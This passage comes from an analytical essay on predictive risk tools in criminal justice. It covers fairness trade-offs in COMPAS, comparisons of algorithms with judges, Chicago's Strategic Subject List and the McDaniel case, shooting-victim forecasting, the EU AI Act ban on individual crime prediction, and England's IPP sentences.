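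| Will not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 40 percent | 27 percent |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups (the positive predictive value, or PPV), and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is much more likely to be flagged in group A. Group A has more true positives, so with the same PPV it must also have more false positives, and it has fewer people who would not reoffend. A larger share of them is therefore flagged.

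A court could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging eight more harmless people in group B, but that would not help group A, and only half of group B's flags would then be correct. It could instead raise the cutoff for group A, which would spare some harmless people but miss more of the group's reoffenders.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. The quantities in the table always satisfy one equation:

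false-positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. By the same equation, if COMPAS had had the same sensitivity and PPV for white defendants as for black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have put the false-positive rate at about 27 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 percent for black defendants.

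Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same holds for people who will reoffend.

A little algebra shows why the conditions conflict. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the harmless people and *y* the average score of the reoffenders, the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 40 percent:

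0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that the forecaster knows for certain who will reoffend. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem also applies to human forecasters, so a county that dropped COMPAS and relied on its judges would face the same conflict.

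Which equality matters more depends largely on what a flag does, and the proofs do not settle the question. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between people in the two groups who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. Suppose each flag in Broward County had added ten weeks in jail. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would then have served about two weeks more, on average, than white defendants. If each flag had instead brought help finding a job, the same gap would have benefited black defendants.

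The proofs also take the base rates as given, although these rates count arrests and charges rather than crimes committed. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to the records and still exaggerate how much crime black defendants commit.

### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

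In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid questioned whether COMPAS predicted reoffending any better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also reported that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions performed nearly as well as COMPAS.

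In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that only six of the 137 inputs go into the risk score, while most of the rest measure what help a person needs. It also suspected that the researchers had tested their two-variable formula on the data they had used to build it. The first point is a useful correction. It makes the result less surprising, because a score with six inputs may well depend mostly on age and criminal record, but it doesn't make COMPAS look any better. equivant also argued that matching a crowd of forecasters confirmed that COMPAS worked well, and cited an AUC of 0.70 as the accepted standard, though ProPublica had measured COMPAS at about 0.66 in Broward County.

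*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models that predict reoffending, reports a mid-range AUC of 0.74 and finds that ordinary regression performs about as well as more complex methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because machine learning helps most with rich material such as images or text, while these models use only a handful of facts about age, work and past crimes.

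Dressel and Farid's finding that untrained people predict recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS has not held up as well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, collected 50 predictions from each of 645 people. Under Dressel and Farid's conditions, they found nearly the same result, with people 64 percent accurate and COMPAS 65 percent. But those conditions were unusually favorable to the participants, because nearly half the defendants reoffended, the descriptions contained only a few useful facts, and participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

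Lin and colleagues changed these conditions. When they asked about violence, which had a base rate of 11 percent, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People who received feedback were right 83 percent of the time. Those who didn't predicted far too much violence and were right only 60 percent of the time, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

The comparison makes COMPAS look slightly better than it is, because predicting that nobody would be violent would also have been right 89 percent of the time. Ranking defendants by risk is a better test. In another set of cases, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts about each defendant, such as employment and drinking. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of the defendants who later went back to prison, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from a random half. An established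 risk tool put 74 percent of them in its riskiest half, and the researchers' own formula put 80 percent there. The extra information improved the formula's predictions but not the participants'. Judges usually have a lot of information and little feedback, so this test resembles their situation more than Dressel and Farid's does. But the participants were members of the public, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

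### Any new offence and violent offences

Most of the figures so far cover any new offence, even a shoplifting charge. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, and flags based on that score were wrong much more often.

| Flag | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, any new offence (ProPublica) | 45 percent | 1.9 | 61 percent |
| Medium or high score, violent offence (ProPublica) | 11 percent | 1.9 | 20 percent |
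| "High risk" of violence (Pollanen) | 17 percent | 4.3 | 47 percent |
| The same flag with rarer violence (Pollanen) | 3 percent | 4.3 | 12 percent |

The first two rows have almost the same likelihood ratio, so COMPAS separated violent reoffenders from everyone else about as well as it separated reoffenders in general. Nearly all of the difference between 61 and 20 percent comes from the base rate.

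Pollanen used a stricter flag, which picked out 40 percent of the violent defendants and 9 percent of the others. In his version of the Broward data, 47 percent of the defendants it flagged were violent. That figure may be too high, because his base rate was 17 percent, compared with 11 percent in Lin and colleagues' sample. At the lower rate, only about 35 percent of those flagged would be violent.

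Courts deciding on release usually face much lower base rates. Pollanen puts the rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2 to 5 percent in most places and often below 2 percent in New York City. At a base rate of 3 percent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. COMPAS's ratio is 4.3, which is typical of current tools. The PSA is unlikely to do better, since a statewide test found AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.66 for violence.

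Rescaling the scores cannot close this gap because it would leave the same people above the cutoff. A higher likelihood ratio would require new facts that distinguish violent defendants from harmless ones, and Pollanen thinks criminal records are unlikely to contain them.

Pollanen compares these figures with American standards of proof. Federal law requires "clear and convincing" evidence of danger before a judge may detain someone as a threat, and federal judges in one survey put that standard at about 75 percent on average. The comparison is only an analogy, because courts do not require a risk tool's flags to be right at any particular rate, and judges consider other evidence too. But a judge who takes "high risk" to mean anything close to a 75 percent chance is badly mistaken. Pollanen proposes printing on each report how often such a flag is right, which is about one time in nine under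 typical conditions.

The objection is much weaker for predictions of any new arrest. If 25 percent of defendants are rearrested, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 will be right about 57 percent of the people it flags. A county can therefore truthfully say that its tool predicts reoffending fairly well, while judges use it to detain people over the risk of a kind of crime it predicts poorly.

### How heavier policing can lower accuracy

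Risk tools depend on records, and people who live where police make more arrests have longer records. Pollanen proves that this can make a flag less reliable for them even if they are no more violent than anyone else. He calls the result the Surveillance Ceiling.

In each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, 3 percent of people will be violent. A tool checks ten risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them. Violent people have the same number of markers on average in both places. Among harmless people, each marker applies to 15 percent in the lightly policed neighbourhood and 35 percent in the heavily policed one. The tool catches 62 percent of violent people in both neighbourhoods, but it flags 1 percent of harmless people in the first and 15 percent in the second. As a result, 64 percent of the people it flags in the first neighbourhood will be violent, compared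 with 11 percent in the second.

Moving the cutoff cannot remove the disadvantage. Adding more markers of the same kind makes the ratio between the two false-positive rates grow exponentially.

The proof applies only to tools that count markers, and it assumes the markers are independent, though the example allows some correlation. It also assumes that violence is equally common in both neighbourhoods. The least realistic assumption is that heavier policing adds markers only to harmless people's records, since violent people in the same neighbourhood would presumably have longer records too. When Pollanen gives those violent people slightly more markers, the tool flags 72 percent of them, and the gap in PPV shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The example also gives the tool a likelihood ratio of 57 in the lightly policed neighbourhood, roughly ten times what real tools achieve, so it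 is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The Broward County data fit the theory in some respects. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false-positive rate for violence, but these figures do not measure how much of the difference came from policing. In ProPublica's data, violence flags were right slightly more often for black defendants (21 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for white defendants) because their recorded base rate was higher. The theorem assumes equal base rates, so the COMPAS results neither refute it nor directly demonstrate it.

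### The comparison with unaided judges

Defenders of risk scores can accept all these error rates and reply that, without a score, a judge still has to make a forecast to decide who goes home, and nobody calculates the judge's false-positive rate. Several criminal defence organisations quoted in Green (2018) took this view in 2017, saying that concerns about racial bias should guide how courts use pretrial tools but should not deter courts from using them.

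The best-known evidence for this defence comes from a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues. Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody can see what detained defendants would have done if released. Some who look safe on paper may have worried the judge for good reason, perhaps because of something they said in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that cases went to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants detained by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

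Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Strict judges picked the additional defendants they detained from all levels of risk, instead of taking the next most dangerous. This fits Dershowitz's comparison of a strict and a lenient judge in Washington. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

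In simulations, the team's algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while detaining the same number of people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Even an algorithm that only imitated the judges' usual decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it was more consistent.

These large potential gains are the strongest reason not to judge risk scores by their false positives alone. But "crime" in this study mainly meant failing to appear in court, which is far more common than violence. The result therefore doesn't show that an algorithm can identify the few defendants who will seriously hurt someone. The algorithm was also more sophisticated than COMPAS or the PSA, and no judge had used it.

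In later work using the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made these mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether to replace all decisions depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges seemed to use relevant details that the tool lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

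### What judges did with the scores

Even an accurate risk score can't prevent harm if judges ignore it. Pollanen cites Megan Stevenson's finding that introducing the PSA in Kentucky had minimal effect on how many people judges detained. He suggests that judges may have sensed how little information a flag carries.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence weakened over time. These departures led to longer sentences for black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences, reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending.

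The first randomised trial of a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe how court staff calculated the PSA for every case from the middle of 2017 but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Of the 1,891 defendants in the early results, about 28 percent were later accused of a new crime and 6 percent of a violent one. The judge released about three-quarters of the defendants without cash bail (money deposited with the court to leave jail) whether or not the PSA was available. The defendants' later behaviour also differed little between the two groups.

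Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to compare how often decisions were wrong with and without the PSA. They could not see what defendants who got cash bail would have done without it. But because the defendants were split at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit a new crime if released. If the judge released fewer of these people with the PSA than without it, the PSA must have helped the judge flag more of them. The same reasoning works for false positives.

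The PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge's decisions agreed with its recommendations in about 75 percent of cases when the judge saw them, compared with 70 percent when the judge did not. Following every recommendation would probably have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more harmless people. Replacing the judge with a large language model of the time also gave worse results.

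This is partly because most defendants do not reoffend, so flagging more of them usually produces more errors, as in Meehl and Rosen's comparison with flagging nobody. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' basic measure counts a missed crime and an unnecessary bail order as one error each. Someone who considered a missed crime much worse could prefer the PSA. The data are also from an early stage of the trial, and with only 109 people accused of new violence, a small effect on violence would have been hard to detect.

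The latest results, from four counties in Utah, show the opposite pattern, with judges much harsher than the PSA. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. When judges did not see the PSA, they imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7 percent of all cases. When they saw it, the figure fell to 46.1 percent. Among cases that qualified for a release recommendation, seeing the PSA reduced the share given cash bail from about 80 to 72 percent.

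The PSA influenced decisions in Utah, though judges still overruled most of its recommendations for release. Whether this was an improvement is a value judgment, and the case for showing judges the PSA is stronger the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail. A simple comparison of rearrests cannot settle the question, because bail affects what defendants are able to do.

Imai and colleagues also question whether risk is the right thing to predict. Two defendants may both be likely to commit a crime if released, but cash bail might prevent one crime and not the other. For a third, bail might even cause a crime. The PSA could give all three the same score, because it estimates what people will do without bail, not how bail would change their behaviour.

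## Police lists of likely offenders: Chicago's Strategic Subject List and the European ban

Courts use risk scores on people already arrested and charged, but in 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people it did not suspect of any particular crime. The department called its forecast the Strategic Subject List, and officers called it the heat list. It estimated the chance that someone would become a "party to violence", as either the shooter or the victim, in the next 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, and researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model.

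The first version of the list came from research showing that murder victims have often been arrested with other murder victims. A person had a first-degree link if they had once been arrested with somebody who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had been arrested with somebody who had, in turn, been arrested with a later victim. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the formula produced odds of death thousands of times those of the general public. These figures probably reflected the shape of the formula's curve more than the actual risk, so the designers capped the score at "500+".

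By the fifth version, the model no longer used the networks. The inputs were the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting and, separately, of a serious assault, their age at their latest arrest, whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling, gang affiliation, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. Younger people scored higher. The New York Times estimated from released data that each assault a person had suffered added about 34 points to the score, while each arrest for a violent offence added about 15.

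Everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if they had no history of violence. In July 2018 that was 399,412 people. Chicago magazine calculated in 2017 that 56 percent of the city's black men in their twenties had a score. Gunshot victims whom the police had never arrested received no score, because the department's records had no identification number for victims.

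A high score could lead to a "custom notification". Police officers, often with a social worker or somebody from the neighbourhood, visited the person at home with a letter that warned of the penalties for further crime, and offered help such as finding work. Under the department's rules, prosecutors would seek the highest possible charges if the person was later charged with an offence. In 2016 the police attempted 1,024 notifications and completed 558, but only 26 people came to a meeting where social workers and others offered support. In four gang raids over six months of the same year, police arrested 280 people who had scores.

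### The first list of 426 people

In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined what happened to the people on the list over the next year. All three researchers worked at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that the department had hired to evaluate the programme.

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to find comparable people another way. The selection process helped because each district was supposed to receive its own top 20, so people with middling scores in quiet districts made the list while similar people in violent districts did not. Headquarters also added and removed names at its own discretion. The researchers could look among 17,754 other people with at least one link to a homicide victim and give the most weight to those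 who resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and past contact with police. The match was good, but the people on the list still had higher average risk scores, 269 compared with 209, and the researchers adjusted for the difference statistically.

The list did not reduce shootings. People on it were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list came out, but homicides were already falling. When the researchers tested a false start date of October 2012, months before the programme began, they found a drop of the same size.

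People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, but the ratio is based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The two groups did not differ significantly in arrests overall. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, which was a forecast of who would be killed. Saunders and colleagues thought this was the most likely explanation for the difference in shooting arrests, though they could not rule out that the list had provoked violence.

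The year may not have tested prevention at all. Commanders received a list of names and almost no guidance on how to use it. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at command meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it, and only one of the 22 districts sent warning letters and visited homes with somebody who could arrange services. Fortune (2016) reports that John Hollywood, one of the three researchers, blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on the idea of prediction.

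Even with better management, however, protecting the people on the list could have prevented few killings. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, three were among the 426 on the list, so 402 would still have died if the police had perfectly protected everyone on it.

Three people on the list, or one in 142, became homicide victims that year, compared with only about one in 2,700 Chicagoans with an arrest record. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 19, far above the 2 to 6 of the tools courts use. But three deaths are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and a high ratio is easier to get when the comparison pool includes people whose last arrest was long ago. More than 99 percent of the people on the list survived the year. Twenty-nine people on the list, or 6.8 percent, were either shot or arrested over a shooting.

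The developers kept improving the model, and by 2015 they reported that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores had been involved in gun violence over 18 months. Nobody outside the project checked that figure. By the time RAND's evaluation of the first version appeared, the department said it had moved on to the fifth, and neither the department nor RAND ever evaluated versions two to five.

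### The Inspector General's findings

The city's Inspector General reviewed the last two versions and published the results in January 2020, shortly after the programme ended. The office called the scores unreliable, mainly because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. Someone who had stayed out of trouble for years kept the old score, while someone arrested for the first time in 2017 had none. The office also found plain errors, such as crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, although these affected only a small share of the people scored.

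Officers often misunderstood the scores. By the department's own count, about 16 percent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members. One district commander put the figure at about 95 percent, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was a gang member. The only training material for commanders described the third version of the model, including its use of co-arrest networks, which the fifth version had dropped. Two commanders did not know of any formal training.

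Any officer could look up a score, and from 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. Some outside agencies had access too, although senior staff told the Inspector General that none did. The county sheriff's office had a data-sharing agreement, the prosecutor's office sometimes received defendants' scores, and police briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or suspect had one.

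The Chicago Office of Inspector General also objected that the models counted arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person. A man could receive a higher score for something he had not done, then a visit because of the score, and then a harsher charge the next time police arrested him. Heavier policing could inflate these scores, as it can inflate scores from the courts' risk tools.

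The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019. Its grant had run out, and it had never obtained a copy of the model from the university that built it. The office recommended deleting the scores from police databases and making sure other agencies could no longer see them.

### Robert McDaniel

In mid-2013, two uniformed officers, a neighbour who worked with the police and another man came to Robert McDaniel's door in the Austin neighbourhood on Chicago's West Side. McDaniel was in his early twenties, and his record consisted of arrests for marijuana and street gambling. The visitors told him that an algorithm had ranked him as more likely than 99.9 percent of Chicagoans to be involved in a shooting, but that it could not predict whether he would be the shooter or the victim. They offered him help with finding a job or with his mental health, and said the police would be watching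 him.

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) recounts what happened next, mostly in McDaniel's own words. Officers began to hang around the shop where he worked and ask his managers about him. They had the owner open a safe, found a small amount of marijuana, and charged McDaniel with possession. His neighbours had seen the police come to his house and leave without arresting him, and began to suspect he was an informer. He talked to a newspaper and later to a documentary crew, hoping to clear his name, but the cameras made people more suspicious, and it didn't help when he explained that a computer had picked him out for reasons nobody would give him.

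Some time after the filming, a man in a passing car shot McDaniel in the knee. McDaniel says someone connected to the gunman later told him that a lot of people didn't believe his story. In August 2020 two men ambushed him in an alley near his home and shot him again.

A police list, like detention, can hide its false positives. If McDaniel is right about why he was attacked, he was a false positive until being on the list led to the attack, and anyone who checked the forecast against hospital records would count it as correct.

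The evidence for this is one man's account. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records because McDaniel did not remember the date, and the police declined to comment on his case. Austin has about 3 percent of Chicago's area and had nearly 10 percent of its homicides in 2020, so McDaniel might have been shot even without the list. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that people on the list were shot more often than similar people not on it. But that is weak evidence about visits like McDaniel's, since fewer than one in twenty of the people they studied were in the police district that made such visits.

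McDaniel's visitors had offered him help. One of them, a former prisoner named Charles Perry, met him again years later and repeated the offer. McDaniel turned it down because he could not trust anything connected with the list.

### Forecasting who will be shot

The best evidence that such forecasts can work comes from the same city and the same police records. For *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on the records of nearly 644,000 people, using 1,411 facts about each person, including their arrests, the crimes they had suffered, and the records of people involved in the same incidents. They then tested the model on a later period not used in training, with 327,181 people who had recently had contact with the police.

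Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 became shooting victims within 18 months, which is about 17 percent, or 106 times the citywide rate. Heller and colleagues also looked at the top 4,244, because that many people were shot in Chicago during the period.

| People flagged | What counted | Flags that were right | Share of the city's victims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
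| First police list, 426 | Killed within 12 months | 3 (0.7 percent) | 0.7 percent | about 19 |
| Heller and colleagues, top 500 | Shot within 18 months | 83 (17 percent) | 2 percent | about 23 |
| Heller and colleagues, top 4,244 | Shot within 18 months | 486 (11 percent) | 11 percent | about 15 |

Most of the difference between 0.7 and 17 percent comes from what the researchers counted, because many more people survive a shooting than die from one. The table therefore does not show that the newer model was 20 times better. But the new forecast was far more useful. It could pick out several hundred people, each with about a one-in-six chance of being shot, and the test was fair.

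The model's likelihood ratios can exceed the plateau in violence prediction because it flags so few people. The 500 people it ranked highest included only 3 percent of the later victims among those it scored, whereas the court tools try to identify half or more of the people who will offend. Even among these 500, five out of six flags were wrong. A third of the city's shooting victims were not in the data because they had too little recent contact with the police to receive a forecast.

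A much simpler formula did nearly as well, as often happens in this field. The 4,244 people ranked highest by an ordinary regression with ten variables included 419 of the victims, compared with 486 for the full model.

### Why the model predicts victims

Heller and colleagues chose to predict shooting victims partly because police can count them. Gunshot victims nearly always go to hospital, and Illinois requires hospitals to report them. Arrest records are much less complete. In the early 2010s, fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than a tenth of its non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. A model trained on arrests therefore predicts whom the police will catch, and nobody can find out how many shooters it misses.

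This choice also addresses part of the worry about race. Black men are heavily over-represented in Chicago's police records, but the model did not overestimate their average risk of being shot. Black men made up 71 percent of shooting victims, and the forecasts closely matched the actual mix of victims. The forecasts were slightly too high for Hispanic people with the highest predicted risk. Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be wrong about individuals, and a programme that served only the people with the highest scores would serve almost no women.

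The stronger reason for predicting victims is that mistakes do less harm. If a city offers counselling to six people to reach the one who would have been shot, the other five lose little, though someone else might have made better use of their places. If the programme halved the risk, it would prevent one shooting for every 12 people enrolled and, by the researchers' estimate of what a shooting costs society, be worth up to $190,900 a person. If the city instead sends police to stop and search the same six people, it intrudes on five who have done nothing to deserve it. Unlike an offer of counselling, the stops may also lead to new arrests that raise these people's scores.

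A forecast of victims is also a poor guide to offenders. The two groups overlap in Chicago, and the people with the highest predicted risk of being shot were more likely than others to be arrested for a shooting. But Heller and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well their model predicts who will shoot, for the same reason they avoided predicting shooters. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they write that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" police from using such forecasts to choose targets.

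Miles Wernick, who led the team behind the Strategic Subject List, told Chicago magazine that the first interest had been in social services and that nobody should use the list to arrest or harass people. But the police owned the list, and an officer could not tell from a score of 480 whether to expect a victim or a gunman. One commander told The Verge, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there."

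A Chicago programme called READI tried to keep the two uses apart. It used a model closely related to Heller's to identify men at very high risk, and community organisations, not the police, offered them a place. The organisers did not share the men's names with law enforcement. Outreach workers could also refer men they knew, and on average those men benefited more than the ones the model had found. But serious violence fell only among the referred men whom the model had also rated as high-risk. Combining human and statistical judgement in this way is more promising than letting an expert override a score, although the evidence comes from one programme. Keeping the police out does not remove every danger. Heller and colleagues warn that even an offer of help can stigmatise or endanger the person who receives it, and one visit seen by neighbours was enough to put McDaniel at risk.

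### Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act

Chicago gave up its list when the money ran out, after seven years of criticism. The European Union banned one kind of individual crime prediction in advance. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act forbids selling or using an AI system that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on how an AI system predicts people like them will behave.

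The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The Act allows AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Software that helps a detective compare a suspect's movements with the time of a robbery is therefore legal. Forecasts of where crime will happen are also generally outside the ban, since it covers predictions about people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the provision does not entirely prohibit crime prediction. Police tools that go beyond profiling to assess the risk of offending are "high-risk" under the Act, as are police tools that predict who will become a victim of crime. Both are subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight.

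In February 2025 the European Commission explained its interpretation of the ban in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a private company can also break the rule if it analyses large amounts of data on behalf of the police to predict who will offend. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

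Chicago's list would be a hard test case for the European ban. A score computed from age, arrests and past injuries looks like profiling, and the police had no specific crime in mind when they visited McDaniel, which suggests the ban would apply. But headquarters staff reviewed the first list and changed some of the names, so the department could have argued that it did not rely solely on the computer. It could also have argued that the first model predicted victims rather than offenders. The ban will stop very little if a quick review by an officer is enough to escape it, so it is better read as requiring the reviewer to bring facts about a crime, not just a second opinion about the person.

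The European ban does not depend on how accurate a prediction is. A profile that was right nine times in ten would be illegal if police used it alone to predict crime, but a nearly useless score could be legal if it added a little to a case already based on evidence. This follows naturally from von Hirsch's view that no quantity of correct predictions can justify punishing a harmless person, though it may seem perverse to anyone who judges forecasts by their error rate. The ban goes further than von Hirsch did, since it applies even when police only want to monitor someone.

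The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August that year. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced action over any of the Act's prohibited practices.

### The British homicide project

Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not bind its government. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch disclosed documents about a Ministry of Justice study that officials had called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The ministry said the study was for research only, to find out whether more data from the police and the prison and probation services could improve existing assessments of the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. Statewatch said the documents also covered data about people without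 convictions, including victims, and about health problems such as self-harm. The ministry denied this and said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction.

According to the ministry, unlike Chicago's list, the project concerned people whom a court had already convicted, and nobody had yet acted on its forecasts. But Chicago's list also began as a research project, and homicide has a much lower base rate than shootings. If one person in 1,000 on probation went on to kill, a flag as informative as the one for Heller's top 500 would be right about 2 percent of the time.

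## England's indefinite sentences for public protection and the effects of a lasting label

From April 2005, judges in England and Wales could imprison people indefinitely on forecasts of serious violence, twenty years before Statewatch disclosed the homicide project. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 had created the sentence, called imprisonment for public protection, or IPP, for people whose crime did not merit a life sentence but whom the court considered dangerous. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment for the crime. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the independent Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him.

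The Act listed 153 violent and sexual offences. If someone committed a serious one, meaning one with a maximum penalty of ten years or more, the judge had to decide whether there was a "significant risk" of serious harm from further listed offences. If the offender was an adult with a previous conviction for any listed offence, the judge had to assume this risk unless it would be unreasonable to do so. The list included affray, which can be a fight outside a pub. Robbery counted as a serious offence, even if the robber only shoved somebody and took a phone. The judge therefore had to start by assuming that a man who committed such a robbery was dangerous if he had an old conviction for affray.

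Politicians still disagree about how serious these crimes were. In July 2026 Baroness Ludford told the House of Lords that many were minor and non-violent. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, called this a "persistent myth" because the law had always required a serious offence (Hansard, *Imprisonment for Public Protection*, 2026). But seriousness depended on the maximum penalty for the type of crime, so a fairly minor instance could qualify.

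Parliament removed the presumption in 2008 and generally limited the sentence to crimes that deserved a tariff of at least two years. By then judges had used it far more than planned. The government had expected about 900 extra prisoners, but courts eventually passed 8,711 of the sentences, according to the Justice Inspectorates' *IPP thematic report* (2023).

### Short tariffs and missing courses

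A prisoner with a short tariff could still be held for a long time. Prisoners usually tried to show that they had become safer by completing courses on anger, drinking or sexual offending. The prisons had planned for a few hundred people, so the courses had long waiting lists, and many local prisons did not offer them. A man with a one-year tariff could finish it before starting the first course on his plan.

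Three such prisoners took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Brett James's tariff was just under two years, Nicholas Wells's was 12 months and Jeffrey Lee's was nine months. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the judges found that Britain had detained the men arbitrarily after their tariffs ended, because it had given them no reasonable chance to take the courses they needed for release.

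Even completing a treatment course could be poor evidence that a prisoner was safe to release. Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017) evaluated the main prison treatment programme for sex offenders in England and Wales by comparing 2,562 men who had taken it with more than 13,000 similar men who had not. Over about eight years, 10 percent of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8 percent of the others. The government withdrew the programme. The two groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture, so the course may not have increased reoffending. Still, the study gave parole panels no reason to treat completion as a sign of lower risk.

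The Ministry of Justice had already accepted in a 2010 policy paper, *Breaking the Cycle*, that the limits on predicting serious offending called into question both who received the sentence and who was suitable for release. Two years later, Parliament abolished the IPP for people convicted from 3 December 2012 onwards, but everyone already serving one stayed under the old rules.

Courts still predict dangerousness after the abolition of the IPP. They can give offenders they judge dangerous an extended sentence, which is a fixed prison term followed by a long period of supervision. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) counts 9,697 people in prison on these sentences in June 2026, more than ever received an IPP. A judge can be just as wrong about these offenders, but their sentences have an end date.

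### Who remains in prison

The number of IPP prisoners who had never been released rose from 24 in June 2005 to 6,078 in June 2012, and has fallen every year since. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) puts it at 832 on 30 September 2026, nearly one in ten of everyone who received the sentence. According to the Law Gazette, the justice secretary, Alex Norris, told MPs that 99 percent of this group had passed their tariff and that 80 percent had done so at least ten years earlier.

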